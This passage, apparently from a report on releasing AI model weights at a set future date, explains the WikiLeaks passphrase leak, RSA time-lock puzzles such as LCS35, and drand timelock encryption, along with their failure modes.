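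That November the Guardian and other papers began to publish edited cables, and attackers tried to knock the WikiLeaks site offline. WikiLeaks asked supporters to host copies of the site. Some copies included the locked file, as the computer scientist Christian Grothoff later testified at Assange's extradition hearing. A London court summarized his testimony in the *USA v Assange annex* (2021). Grothoff thought someone had probably copied the file by accident, along with thousands of others. Stöcker traces the file to a set of data that Daniel Domscheit-Berg, the group's German spokesman, had taken from the server without knowing the cables were in it. Supporters then spread the data through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central copy to delete.

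Leigh's book about WikiLeaks, published on 1 February 2011, contained the complete passphrase. Anyone could now get both it and the file, but for almost seven months hardly anyone realised that the passphrase opened the file.

A feud led to the cables' exposure. Domscheit-Berg had left WikiLeaks and started a competitor, OpenLeaks, and people around that project began to talk about the hidden cables to show that Assange could not be trusted. Someone told the German weekly Der Freitag where to find the password. On 25 August the paper reported that the password was publicly available, but did not say where. On the evening of 31 August a blogger, Nigel Parry, matched the passphrase to the file and tweeted the location. Within an hour somebody had uploaded the decrypted cables, including the names of informants. Cryptome had them by the next morning. Grothoff concluded from an internal US report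 that the American government had also used the passphrase from the book that morning to get its own copy. On 2 September WikiLeaks published the whole set itself.

WikiLeaks (2011) accused the Guardian's journalist of "gross negligence or malice" and of violating a signed security agreement. In a statement that Boing Boing (2011) printed in full, the Guardian replied that WikiLeaks had promised to take the file down after a few hours, and had later let versions with the same password onto file-sharing networks. It added that Assange had raised no concern when the book appeared, or at a friendly two-hour meeting with the paper's editor on 4 August.

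The Guardian's complaint about the abandoned file is fair. Its other defence, that it understood the *password* to be temporary, rests on a mistake about how encrypted files work. A website can cancel a password because it checks the password at every login, but a passphrase decrypts a file without any outside check, so it works for as long as a copy of the file exists. Schneier (2011) observed in *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published* that publishing encryption keys is almost always a bad idea. He also asked whether WikiLeaks had used the same key for its insurance file, which WikiLeaks denied.

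WikiLeaks had few options once the book was out. It did not control the copies and could not change their passphrase, and Grothoff pointed out that a public warning might have sent more people looking for the file. A supplier whose key leaked in 2027 would face the same problem with the recipient. It could ask the recipient to delete the locked file, but that would strongly hint that the key was now worth looking for.

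Assange's passphrase was a readable description of what was in the file, which made it an appealing detail to include in a book. A supplier can make such a leak less likely by having a machine generate a random key, use it and split it into shares without anyone ever seeing it whole. The supplier should also use a new key for every file, including test copies and copies for inspectors.

Separate keys protect a supplier less when it has several recipients. Suppose it gives the same model to five states, each with its own key, and each key has an independent 2% chance of leaking before 2029. The chance of at least one leak is almost 10%. A leaked key would open only one state's file, and the supplier would know where to start its investigation, but whoever opened that file would have the same weights as in the other four.

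## Locking the key to a long computation

A supplier can lock the key behind a calculation that takes years. It hands over the calculation with the locked file, and the recipient obtains the 32-byte key by completing the calculation, without asking anyone. No one holds the key in the meantime, so a later government has no keyholder to pressure. The weakness is that some computers get through the steps of the calculation much faster than others.

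### Why the steps have to follow one another

In the simplest puzzle, the supplier would encrypt the real key under a second key, short enough that one machine would need 757 days on average to find it by trial and error. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) considered and rejected this design in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*. The search is easy to divide among machines, so 757 of them would finish in about a day. The solving time also depends on luck, since a solver might try the right key first or last.

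They wanted a computation in which every step needs the result of the step before, so that extra machines are no help. (Two women, they pointed out, can't have a baby in 4.5 months.) They chose repeated squaring with remainders. The solver squares a number, divides by a large number *N*, keeps the remainder, and squares that. The remainder after dividing by *N* is written "mod *N*". To hide a key *K* for *T* seconds, the supplier does the following:

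1. It picks two large random primes, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *N*. It also works out φ(*N*) = (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which it keeps secret.
2. It estimates how many squarings the solver can do per second, *S*, and sets the number of squarings at *t* = *TS*.
3. It picks a starting number *a* and computes *b* = *a*^(2^*t*) mod *N* by a shortcut.
4. It hands over *N*, *a*, *t* and the sum *K* + *b* mod *N*, and erases everything else.

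Each squaring doubles the exponent, so after *t* squarings the solver has *b* and can subtract it to get *K*. The puzzle fits in less than a kilobyte.

The shortcut uses Euler's theorem, by which the powers of *a* modulo *N* repeat every φ(*N*) steps. The supplier can therefore replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by φ(*N*). If *t* is 80 trillion, 2^*t* has about 24 trillion decimal digits, but the remainder has no more digits than *N*.

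### The puzzle with N = 253

The MIT puzzle described below came with a small example, which Jane Street, a trading firm, reproduces on its engineering blog. Here *p* is 11, *q* is 23, *N* is 253, the starting number is 2 and *t* is 10. The solver has to go through all ten squarings:

| Squaring | Calculation | Remainder mod 253 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2² = 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4² = 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 16² = 256 | 3 |
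| 4 | 3² = 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 9² = 81 | 81 |
| 6 | 81² = 6,561 | 236 |
| 7 | 236² = 55,696 | 36 |
| 8 | 36² = 1,296 | 31 |
| 9 | 31² = 961 | 202 |
| 10 | 202² = 40,804 | 71 |

If the key is 100, the supplier hands over 100 + 71 = 171, and the solver subtracts 71 at the end.

The supplier knows that φ(253) = 10 × 22 = 220. It divides the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by 220 and gets a remainder of 144, so it only needs to compute 2^144 mod 253. Since 144 = 128 + 16, it can multiply 2^128, which is 36 mod 253 (the seventh line of the table), by 2^16, which is 9 mod 253 (the fourth line). The product is 324, and subtracting 253 leaves 71.

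That took seven squarings and a multiplication instead of ten squarings, which is only a small saving. But the supplier's work barely grows with *t*. With a 2,048-bit *N*, the supplier needs roughly 2,100 squarings to prepare a puzzle that takes the solver 80 trillion.

A solver who knew φ(*N*) could take the same shortcut, but finding it is as hard as factoring *N*. The sum of the two primes is always *N* − φ(*N*) + 1, which is 34 in the example, and 11 and 23 are the only two numbers with a sum of 34 and a product of 253. Every lock of this kind therefore depends on *N* being too hard to factor. Hall's *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* covers the factoring of RSA-260, a 260-digit number that was the record in 2026. A 2,048-bit *N* has 617 digits.

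Small numbers can also make the sequence repeat early. Here the 21st squaring gives 4 again, so the solver could find the result of the billionth squaring from its position in the loop. Rivest and colleagues expected large random primes to avoid short loops with overwhelming probability.

### LCS35

In April 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science marked its 35th anniversary by sealing a time capsule. It planned to open the capsule after another 35 years, or earlier if someone solved a puzzle called LCS35 that Ronald Rivest had made for the occasion. The puzzle had a 2,048-bit *N*, and solving it required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings.

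Rivest explained the method behind the 35-year estimate in a 2019 talk, transcribed in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. A computer in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings a second in Java. At that speed the puzzle would have taken about 840 years, but Rivest assumed that computers would get 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster by 2034, which implies about 195,000 squarings a second by 2034.

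Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found the solution on 15 April 2019 after three years and three months of computing, according to Rivest's slides *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). His machine had an Intel Core i7-6700, a chip found in ordinary PCs, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* reports that he used a single core for the job. His average works out at nearly 780,000 squarings a second, about four times the rate Rivest had expected for 2034.

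On 10 May a second team, led by the technology executive Simon Peffers, finished the same puzzle after two months of computing. The team used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure for a particular task. On the mailing list of GMP, the free arithmetic library that Fabrot had used, a contributor put the FPGA's time at 70 nanoseconds per squaring. Fabrot's processor took about 1,300 nanoseconds.

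Neither solver skipped any squarings. Rivest told MIT that this part of the challenge was unbroken, but that the resources needed for one squaring "have been reduced by much more than I predicted". LCS35 is therefore some evidence that the steps cannot be skipped, but not much, because few people seem to have tried. Rivest said he had no idea anyone was working on it.

It is stronger evidence about how much solvers' hardware can differ. The 1996 paper argued that differences in speed would be manageable, because consumers could buy machines nearly as fast as those of large intelligence agencies. Yet two solvers who finished within four weeks of each other, neither of them an intelligence agency, differed in speed by a factor of almost 20.

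### Setting the delay for the 757-day example

If the supplier wants the 757-day wait of the running example and knows only these two machines, it has to decide which one the recipient will use.

| Machine the supplier plans for | Squarings in the puzzle | Time on Fabrot's processor | Time on the FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | About 51 trillion | 757 days | About 39 days |
| FPGA | About 990 trillion | About 40 years | 757 days |

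If the supplier sets the length of the computation for an ordinary processor, a recipient with the FPGA has the weights by mid-January 2027. If it sets the length for the FPGA, a recipient with an ordinary computer waits until 2067, when the model will be obsolete. Any length in between gives the fast solver access too early and the slow one access too late.

Abadi, Grigor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles* that the supplier has to plan for the fastest solver in the world to keep the file closed until the release date. They also note that earlier work had not defined an upper bound, a time by which an ordinary solver is sure to finish. A state that has given up its AI programme cares at least as much about this upper bound as about the minimum time the file stays closed.

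Giving the recipient a copy of the best available chip along with the puzzle would help a good deal, leaving only the gap between that chip and any faster one somebody might build by 2029. But the supplier doesn't know how large that gap will be, and a safety margin lengthens the recipient's wait. If the supplier allows for chips ten times as fast as the one it hands over, the recipient waits almost 21 years. If it allows for chips only twice as fast, the wait is a little over four years, but a solver whose chip is three times as fast still gets in early.

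The same margins are much less of a problem for short delays. With a tenfold margin, a puzzle meant to last a month keeps an honest solver waiting ten months. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles were best suited to delays of under a month, mainly because longer ones would tie up a computer.

Recipients without a fast chip could hire someone who has one. Abadi and colleagues designed a protocol in which outside helpers do the squaring without learning the hidden message, and a program on a blockchain pays them only if they deliver a correct answer before a deadline. This would suit a company better than a state, because the supplier's government could pressure the helpers to refuse by threatening their export licences, which they may value more than the payment.

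### How the faster chip works

Rivest and colleagues noticed in 1996 that some work *within* each squaring could run in parallel, and the FPGA team used this parallelism. Its squaring method came from Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University in Turkey. Jane Street describes a 1,024-bit version of the design, which saves time in two places.

Carrying is one limit on how fast a chip can square a large number. When someone adds 1 to 9,999 on paper, the carry passes through every digit before the answer is final. When a chip squares a 1,024-bit number, a carry may have to pass through hundreds of digits, and the chip can't run faster than its slowest path allows. Öztürk's design splits the number into 64 words of 16 bits each and gives every word a spare bit. A carry then only has to move into the neighbouring word, so the chip can start the next squaring without finishing the carries across the whole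 number.

The other is division. Squaring a 1,024-bit number gives up to 2,048 bits, and the chip has to reduce the result by taking a remainder. It does this by looking up remainders that the designers calculated in advance, instead of dividing. In the last line of the small example, the square of 202 is 40,804. If a table already lists the remainder of 40,000 as 26, the chip can add 26 + 804 and get 830. This is shorter than 40,804 and has the same remainder, 71, so the chip can use it for the next squaring without reducing it further.

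In late 2019 the VDF Alliance, an industry group, held a contest for faster versions, using a 1,024-bit number. A VDF, or verifiable delay function, is a slow calculation whose result is quick to check. The first round cut the time per squaring from 50 nanoseconds to 28.6, and all the entries adapted Öztürk's design, according to Supranational's *VDF FPGA Competition Round 1 Report* (2019). One entrant, the Jane Street engineer Eric Pearson, later got his version down to 25.2 nanoseconds. He then tried a different method of taking remainders. The resulting circuit was less than half the size and used about half the energy per squaring, but it took 46 nanoseconds.

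So a few months of modest competition nearly halved the time. Such hardware is also cheap to rent. Jane Street gives a price of under $3 an hour for an FPGA, so two months of computing costs less than $5,000. A state or a large company could order a chip that only does squaring, which would probably be faster still.

Mathematics gives only a weak guarantee about how fast squaring could become. *Lower bounds for the depth of modular squaring* (Wesolowski and Williams, 2020) proves that in any circuit that squares every 2,048-bit input correctly, the longest path passes through at least 12 two-input logic gates, one more than is needed just to combine 2,048 bits. If each gate took 10 picoseconds and the wiring took no time, 12 gates would take 0.12 nanoseconds, almost 600 times less than the 2019 chip takes. Nobody knows how to build a circuit close to that fast, and real wires do take time,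 but the proof doesn't rule it out.

### The replacement puzzle, CSAIL2019

Rivest published a successor, CSAIL2019, within weeks. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) describes it as having a 3,072-bit *N* and needing 2^56 squarings, or about 72 quadrillion. This is roughly 900 times as many as LCS35 needed. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years, which would take it to 2034, the original target.

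To finish in 15 years, a solver would have to average about 6.6 nanoseconds per squaring. The 2019 FPGA took 70 nanoseconds per squaring on a shorter number, and at that speed the puzzle would take 160 years. Rivest had again counted on much faster hardware. No full solution is known.

CSAIL also accepts solutions to easier milestone versions, with 2^28, 2^29 and so on up to 2^55 squarings. At 70 nanoseconds per squaring, the easiest takes 19 seconds, and the version with 2^45 takes about four weeks. A supplier could offer prizes for similar milestones. This would give it public evidence of how fast solvers are getting and help it set the length of later puzzles, but the supplier would not learn about anyone who kept a fast chip secret.

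The inventor of time-lock puzzles kept a human fallback for the new time capsule, even though it holds only souvenirs. If nobody has solved the puzzle by September 2033, the director of CSAIL will open the capsule anyway, at a celebration in 2034. If there is no director, MIT's president will appoint someone to do it.

### Whether the multiplication algorithms of 2026 help a solver

In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies two *n*-bit numbers in fewer than *n* log *n* operations. Harvey (2026), who had helped establish that bound, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that mathematicians had widely believed it to be the best possible. Squaring is a kind of multiplication, so it is reasonable to ask whether time-lock puzzles now open sooner.

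They do not at 3,072 bits. The first version of the algorithm lowers the exponent of log *n* from 1 to 1 − 2^−182. For *n* = 3,072, this would save about four parts in 10^55 if the two methods were otherwise equally efficient, which they aren't. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overheads are too large for it to be useful at any practical size. A related result speeds up the Fourier transform, which is often used to multiply very long numbers. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, describes it as faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense", and software doesn't normally use Fourier transforms for numbers as short as 3,072 bits anyway.

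These results count total operations, but a puzzle's delay depends on the number of rounds that must run one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions in total, but with enough adders it takes only three rounds, because the eight numbers become four sums, then two, then one. Harvey's figures are totals, like the seven additions, and so is the November result that Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. That result reduces the Fourier transform of *N* samples to about *N* times the square root of log *N* operations. A chip that squares numbers as fast as possible already does as much as it can at once, so cutting the total might save electricity or space on the chip without shortening the delay.

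A puzzle would open early if someone found a shallower circuit for squaring, a way to factor *N*, or a way to reach the last remainder without computing the others. Nobody has proved that this last shortcut is impossible. People believe it is because good mathematicians have failed to find one, which was also the basis for the belief about *n* log *n*. A supplier that locks up a dangerous model for two years ought to allow some margin for such discoveries, though it is hard to say how much.

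### A minimum effort, not a date

Sayadi, Jin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* that such puzzles are really "step-locks", because they fix the number of steps but not their speed. The delay also begins only when somebody starts computing. Rivest and colleagues warned that a solver who starts a ten-year puzzle five years late will finish about five years late. LCS35 took 39 months to compute but was solved 20 years after it was set, mostly because Fabrot did not start until about 2016.

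The recipient therefore has to start the computation on 6 December 2026 and keep it running. If it trusts the supplier at first and switches the machine on only after a cut-off on 1 March 2027, a 757-day puzzle lasts until late March 2029. Thirty days of power cuts and repairs would delay the finish by another 30 days. The machine needs little electricity. Pearson's contest chip drew at most 48 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb. A supplier therefore could not rely on a promise by the recipient to leave the puzzle alone while relations were good, because the recipient could break that promise with one small machine in a basement.

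A single error ruins every later result, so the solver should save its work regularly and run the same calculation on a second machine. It can also do the whole calculation modulo *N* × *c*, where *c* is a prime number it chooses. Since it knows that φ(*c*) is *c* − 1, it can use the supplier's shortcut to calculate the correct remainder modulo *c* at any point and compare that with the remainder of its own result. Errors can be rare, and Fabrot told the developers of GMP that their software had done all 79.7 trillion squarings without failing once.

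Before it gives anything up, the recipient should also make sure that the puzzle contains the right key. A false puzzle looks just like a genuine one, and the recipient would not discover the difference until 2029. The supplier could prove the puzzle is genuine by revealing *p* and *q*, but that would open the lock. The isolated machine that encrypts the weights during a joint inspection could also create the puzzle, with both sides checking the program, and then destroy the primes. Otherwise, the supplier would need to prove mathematically that the puzzle contains the right key without disclosing the key. Rivest and colleagues, discussing a different lock in the same paper, called such proofs possible in principle but difficult. Such proofs have since become much more practical.

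If the supplier keeps the primes and the recipient's machine fails, the supplier can work out the key in a fraction of a second and send it. But anyone who steals the primes can work out the key just as quickly, so keeping them carries much of the risk of storing the key itself.

If the supplier is releasing several models in stages, it can link their puzzles. In the chained design that Abadi and colleagues extend, the answer to each puzzle contains what the solver needs to begin the next. Three models due after one, two and three years would require six machine-years of squaring with separate puzzles, but three with a chain. The recipient also gets an early sign of good faith when the first key works, while it may still be able to restart its own programme.

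For release on a particular day, the 1996 paper recommended having trusted agents publish a secret at the agreed time, which public networks can now do. A puzzle could still serve as a backup in case a network closed down. The supplier would have to make the puzzle long enough that even a fast solver could not finish before the release date, so most recipients would finish years after it.

### Puzzles that do not use squaring

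All of this depends on factoring being hard. A puzzle built from hash functions, which are quick and thoroughly studied, would avoid that dependence, but the supplier would have no secret shortcut. If the solver had to hash a number, hash the result, and repeat this a trillion times, the supplier would have to do the trillion steps as well.

Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan proved in 2011 that no cleverer design avoids this. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Ananth and Lin, 2026) restates their theorem, which treats the hash function as ideal, meaning that it gives an unpredictable answer to every new input. If the supplier uses the function *q* times to make a puzzle, an attacker with many processors can open it in a number of rounds proportional to *q*. Roughly, only the *q* inputs that the supplier used can affect the solution. In each round, the attacker simulates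 an honest solver, guessing any hash answers it lacks, and then looks up all the real answers in parallel. Each round uncovers another of the supplier's inputs unless none that matter are left to find.

The theorem limits the supplier's total work, but the supplier can divide that work among machines. It could have 757 processors each repeatedly hash a different random starting number for a day. It would then encrypt the second starting number with the first result, the third with the second result, and so on, and lock the key with the last result. The solver gets only the first starting number, so it has to do the 757 days of hashing in order. For an AI company with large data centres, 757 processor-days is a small expense. A breakthrough in factoring would not break this puzzle, but faster hashing chips could still open it early.

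Lattice puzzles, which are based on the problem of recovering a secret from many slightly inaccurate equations, give the supplier a shortcut without relying on factoring. In the 2024 construction that Ananth and Lin summarise, the work of making a puzzle grows with the square root of the delay, ignoring security overheads. A puzzle of 10^15 steps would take the supplier the equivalent of about 32 million steps to make. The construction relies on an unusual version of the lattice assumption, and on a separate assumption that its steps cannot run in parallel. Researchers hoped that lattices would also resist quantum computers. The quantum attack that Vitalik lists among recent AI discoveries makes that seem less likely, though it concerns lattices with extra structure and may not apply to these puzzles.

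Ananth and Lin got around the 2011 theorem by making the puzzle a quantum state. An attacker can copy an ordinary puzzle onto a thousand machines and give each one a different part of the search, but nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so an attacker with one puzzle has to do the search in one place. The supplier encodes a random string in one of about *T*² possible ways and adds a hash that lets the solver recognise the right one. A quantum search through *T*² possibilities takes about *T* rounds, and Ananth and Lin proved that an attacker also needs on the order of *T* rounds, however many queries it makes in each.

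This is not feasible as a lock for 2029, because the recipient would have to keep a delicate quantum state intact for two years while a quantum computer worked on it without interruption. There would be no second copy, so if the state decayed, the release would fail permanently.

Sayadi and colleagues address the hardware problem more directly by tying the puzzle to one chip, called a physical unclonable function. Tiny manufacturing differences give the chip its own output for each input and its own speed in producing it. The supplier feeds the chip a secret input and derives a key from the output. The solver must then try inputs on the same chip until one matches the secret input. A faster computer doesn't help, because only this chip can produce the outputs.

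A single search could end early by luck, so the scheme runs many small ones in sequence. If each search were equally likely to end at any point up to its maximum, a single search averaging 757 days would have a standard deviation of about 437 days. With 10,000 short searches adding up to the same average, the standard deviation of the total time would be about four days. The prototype, built on an FPGA, ran close to the predicted times.

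Of the designs here, this one comes closest to measuring time itself, but the recipient would have to hold the chip for two years, and the key would be lost if the chip broke. A national laboratory might also be able to model the chip in software, since machine-learning attacks have defeated many chips of this type, and the model could run on thousands of computers at once. The authors say that their prototype demonstrates timing and error correction, but that resistance to such attacks remains an open problem. They suggest the design for inheritances and cryptocurrency wallets, whose owners are less likely to have the equipment to model the chip.

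## Locking the key to a date with a public network

A puzzle opens when somebody finishes a computation, which may be years before or after the date the supplier intended. To set the release date, the supplier can encrypt the key to a value that nobody knows yet and that a group of independent operators will publish on that date. Cryptographers call this timelock encryption. Tim May, the founder of the crypto-anarchist movement, proposed it on a mailing list in 1993. *tlock* (Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, 2023) describes a version that works with an existing public network.

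Their software opens a lock in about a millisecond on a desktop processor, so the speed of the recipient's machine no longer matters. But the supplier and the recipient now depend on the operators. If enough operators acted together, they could open the file early, and if they shut the network down, the file may never open.

### The League of Entropy

The operators belong to the League of Entropy, a consortium that has run since 2019. Its founding members were the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL, Kudelski Security, the software company Protocol Labs and the University of Chile, according to the League's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service*. The League mainly produces random numbers. Its members jointly publish one every few seconds, which no single member can predict or influence, and lotteries and blockchains use these numbers to pick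 winners.

The members run software called drand, short for "distributed randomness". Protocol Labs looked after it for four years, then moved the team into a separate private company, Randamu, according to drand's *announcing randamu*.

In 2026 the League described itself as 15 independent organisations on its membership page, drand's *Join us as a partner!*. An older directory listed 24 partners by country, including eight at least partly in the United States, six in Switzerland and three in China. In July 2025 Randamu (2025) announced that Chengdu University of Information Technology had joined and was hosting a node, the League's word for a member's server. About a week later it announced that the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona had also joined. The operators do not all answer to one government, which helps when the guarantee is between rival states.

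### A secret that no member holds

Each of the League's networks has a group secret, a very large number *s* that has never existed on any one machine. The members create it with the method for splitting a key described earlier, in which each holder gets one point on a line and any two points reveal the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Here every member draws a line of its own through a random number and sends each of the others a point. Each member then adds up the points it has received. With three members and tiny numbers, it looks like this:

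| Line drawn by | Random number | Slope | Point sent to A | Point sent to B | Point sent to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Sum | 7 | 6 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

A, B and C end up with the shares 13, 19 and 25, which lie on a line that starts at 7. The group secret is 7, the sum of 4, 2 and 1, but nobody has ever added those numbers together. Any two members could work out the secret from their shares. A and B, for instance, would double A's share and subtract B's, which gives 26 − 19 = 7.

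Quicknet, the network that supports timelock encryption, started on 23 August 2023 with 22 nodes, any 12 of which could together produce a signature (drand, 2023). It runs in numbered rounds, one every three seconds, and in each round the members sign the round number. Anyone can therefore work out today what message quicknet will sign at a given time in January 2029. This isn't possible on the League's older default network, where each signed message also includes the previous signature.

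### Why a signature works as a decryption key

The signatures use points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can quickly compute *sG*, the result of adding a point *G* to itself *s* times, even if *s* has 77 digits. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from *sG* to *s* on an ordinary computer. The network can therefore publish *P* = *sG*₁ as its public key, where *G*₁ is a fixed point that everyone knows.

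A public hash function *H* turns a round number ρ into a point *H*(ρ) in a second group of points. The signature for that round is π = *sH*(ρ). No member can calculate it alone, so each member multiplies *H*(ρ) by its own share and publishes the result, called a partial signature. Anyone can combine enough of these to get the full signature. In the small example, A publishes 13*H*(ρ) and B publishes 19*H*(ρ). Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives the signature, 7*H*(ρ), without revealing either member's share.

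The remaining ingredient is a pairing, a function *e* that takes one point from each group and has the property

*e*(*aG*₁, *bG*₂) = *e*(*G*₁, *G*₂)^(*ab*).

The multipliers *a* and *b* come out as exponents, so it makes no difference which of the two points carried which multiplier. To lock something to round ρ, the supplier picks a secret random number *r* and hands over *U* = *rG*₁. It can then reach the same value in advance that the recipient will reach from the signature:

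*e*(*P*, *H*(ρ))^*r* = *e*(*G*₁, *H*(ρ))^(*rs*) = *e*(*rG*₁, *sH*(ρ)) = *e*(*U*, π).

The supplier calculates the left-hand side from the network's public key, the round number and *r*, without knowing *s*. The recipient calculates the right-hand side from *U* and the published signature, without knowing *r*. Suppose *s* is 7, *r* is 3 and *H*(ρ) is 5*G*₂. The supplier gets the exponent 7 × 5 × 3 and the recipient gets 3 × 7 × 5, both 105. Before the signature appears, an outsider has only *P*, *U* and the round number, and cryptographers believe finding the shared value from these is infeasible.

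In the full scheme, the supplier hides a key *M* with the help of a random string σ:

1. It sets *r* to a hash of σ and *M* together, and computes *U* = *rG*₁.
2. It computes *V* by XORing σ with a hash of the shared value.
3. It computes *W* by XORing *M* with a hash of σ.

The recipient uses the signature to get σ from *V*, and then uses σ to get *M* from *W*. It then recalculates *r* and checks that *rG*₁ equals *U*, to detect tampering with the locked key. The algebra is the same in quicknet, which swaps the roles of the two groups to shorten its signatures from 96 bytes to 48.

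Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published this method in 2001 so that anyone could encrypt a message to a name or an email address. A trusted authority would issue the matching private key to the owner of that name or address. Gailly and colleagues noticed that the League was already doing the authority's job. The round number takes the place of the name, and the signature is the private key.

### Locking the example key

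Quicknet produces one round every three seconds, which is 28,800 a day. The first round of 6 December 2026 is 34,570,612. The first round of 1 January 2029 comes 757 days, or 21,801,600 rounds, later, so it will be round 56,372,212. Counting forward from a publicly recorded round gives the same number. A prize draw run through Rafflex (2026) used round 29,554,314, which fell at 19:45:06 UTC on 14 June 2026.

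The supplier encrypts the terabyte with the 32-byte key as before, and locks only the key to round 56,372,212. The League's software writes that number into the header of the locked file, along with a fingerprint of the network, so that the recipient knows which signature to fetch. The supplier does not have to ask or notify the League. An offline machine can do the locking, since it needs only the network's public key.

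But a dishonest supplier could write 56,372,212 in the header and encrypt the key to a round in 2060, or encrypt the wrong key. A trial with a dummy key and a round five minutes ahead would show that the software works, but not that the real lock is correct. As with a puzzle, the two sides could create the real lock during the joint inspection or rely on a mathematical proof, which here has to cover the round as well as the key. drand (2023) mentions that a developer, Timofey Luin, has measured the performance of such "verifiable timelock encryption".

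### A colluding majority

Twelve of the original 22 nodes could combine their shares to compute *s*, produce the signature for every future round and open every file locked to quicknet. Outsiders would see nothing, because the nodes would do this on their own computers while the network went on publishing as usual. Alternatively, each of the twelve could sign round 56,372,212 two years early and pass the result to the recipient. That would open only the files locked to that round, and no node would have to give up its share.

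Fewer than 12 organisations have to cooperate, because some run several nodes. quicknet started with 18 organisations, according to drand's *Timelock Encryption*. It had four more nodes than organisations, so eight organisations would have had 12 nodes between them if they included all those with extra nodes. Bribing or coercing eight organisations in several countries is difficult, but a state that wants a frontier model badly enough might try. The League chose its members for their experience in running critical infrastructure, but a university computing department may still not be able to hold out against a foreign intelligence service.

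*drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a software flaw that made collusion unnecessary for eight months. A version released in June 2024 let one operator send commands to other operators' nodes as if it owned them. That operator could have started a change of membership, accepted it on everyone else's behalf, removed some of the other members, and repeated this until its own nodes were enough to recover *s*. A member writing its own version of the software reported the flaw on 18 February 2025, and Randamu had a corrected version ready the next day.

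McClurg is confident that nobody used the flaw against a major network, because an attack would have been "loud and immediately obvious". A public network can recover from such an attack by starting again with a new secret, but this would not protect a supplier's locked file that is already abroad, because a thief would need *s* only once to unlock it.

Kudelski Security reviewed the timelock software in 2023 and found one high-severity issue, five medium and three low. None would have exposed existing files, and the developers fixed them all, according to drand's *Security Assessment of our tlock scheme*. The review covered the code that locks and unlocks files, whereas the 2024 flaw was in the code that manages the members. Kudelski was a founding member of the League, so a supplier may want a second opinion from someone less involved. McClurg wrote that the project hoped to raise money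 for more audits and had not been able to fund rewards for bug reports. The developers expected the design to stay secure for at least five years because they thought a quantum computer able to break it was unlikely to exist within five to ten years.

### What old shares are worth

The League uses resharing to ensure that locked files can still be opened as members come and go. The outgoing group splits its shares among the incoming group so that the new shares lie on a new curve with the same starting height. This keeps *s* and the public key the same, so a file locked in 2026 will still open in 2029 even if every operator has changed.

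In the small example, suppose the new line has a slope of 2. It still starts at 7, so the new shares are 9, 11 and 13. Someone who has A's old share (13) and B's new one (11) gets 2 × 13 − 11 = 15, which is wrong. A thief who steals one share a year therefore makes no progress. But A's and B's old shares together still give 7.

drand's *Security Model* recommends frequent resharing and points out that current members reject partial signatures made with an old share. This protects the live network. It doesn't protect a locked file, because someone with enough old shares can compute *s* at home and has no need for the current members to accept anything. Departed members are a particular worry, since they no longer have much reason to guard their old shares. They are supposed to erase them, but nobody can prove that a copy no longer exists.

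This weakness can last for years, as the default network shows. The League relaunched it in July 2020 with nine nodes and a threshold of five, according to drand (2020). If resharing has preserved its secret since then, any five of the original operators who kept their shares could still calculate it, however large the network has become. quicknet is better protected because it began with a threshold of 12. But resharing every quarter will add eight more sets of shares in 2027 and 2028, and the file stays closed only if no attacker ever obtains enough shares from any one set.

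### When the network stops for a while

If 11 of the 22 nodes go offline, the other 11 are one short of the threshold and the network stops. An attacker could cause this by flooding the nodes with traffic. Some operators might also shut down their nodes on purpose, and based on the figures from quicknet's launch, seven organisations would be enough. A majority threshold makes blocking a release about as hard as bringing it forward.

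A temporary outage does little harm to a recipient that has waited two years. quicknet's settings allow a round every two seconds while the nodes catch up on missed rounds. If the network were down for the whole of 31 December 2028 and came back at midnight, nodes working through the 28,800 missed rounds in order would reach the one the recipient needs after 16 hours. An outage in 2027 would have no effect on the release.

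Drand's *testnet ceremony post mortem* (2024) reports that the League's test networks stopped for about 45 minutes in February 2024. One of them needed seven of its 12 nodes to operate. Two nodes had failed to complete the previous resharing, nine months earlier, so only ten could contribute, and losing four of those would halt the network. A network can therefore run for months with a smaller safety margin than its published node count and threshold imply.

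Operators can't easily block one file, because they publish a single signature per round for everybody and don't know what people have locked to it. A government that learned the round number could ask operators to skip only that round, which they could do with modified software. The supplier can guard against this with little effort by locking the key separately to each of the first thousand rounds of 2029, so that the signature from any one of them would open it.

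### When the network closes for good

According to the League's documentation, its members would delete their keys if it shut down. Files locked to later dates would then stay closed until quantum computers could break the encryption. Deletion makes sense for people who fear early opening, since abandoned key shares would be an easy target. But it would be disastrous for a state that had given up its AI programme in return for the file.

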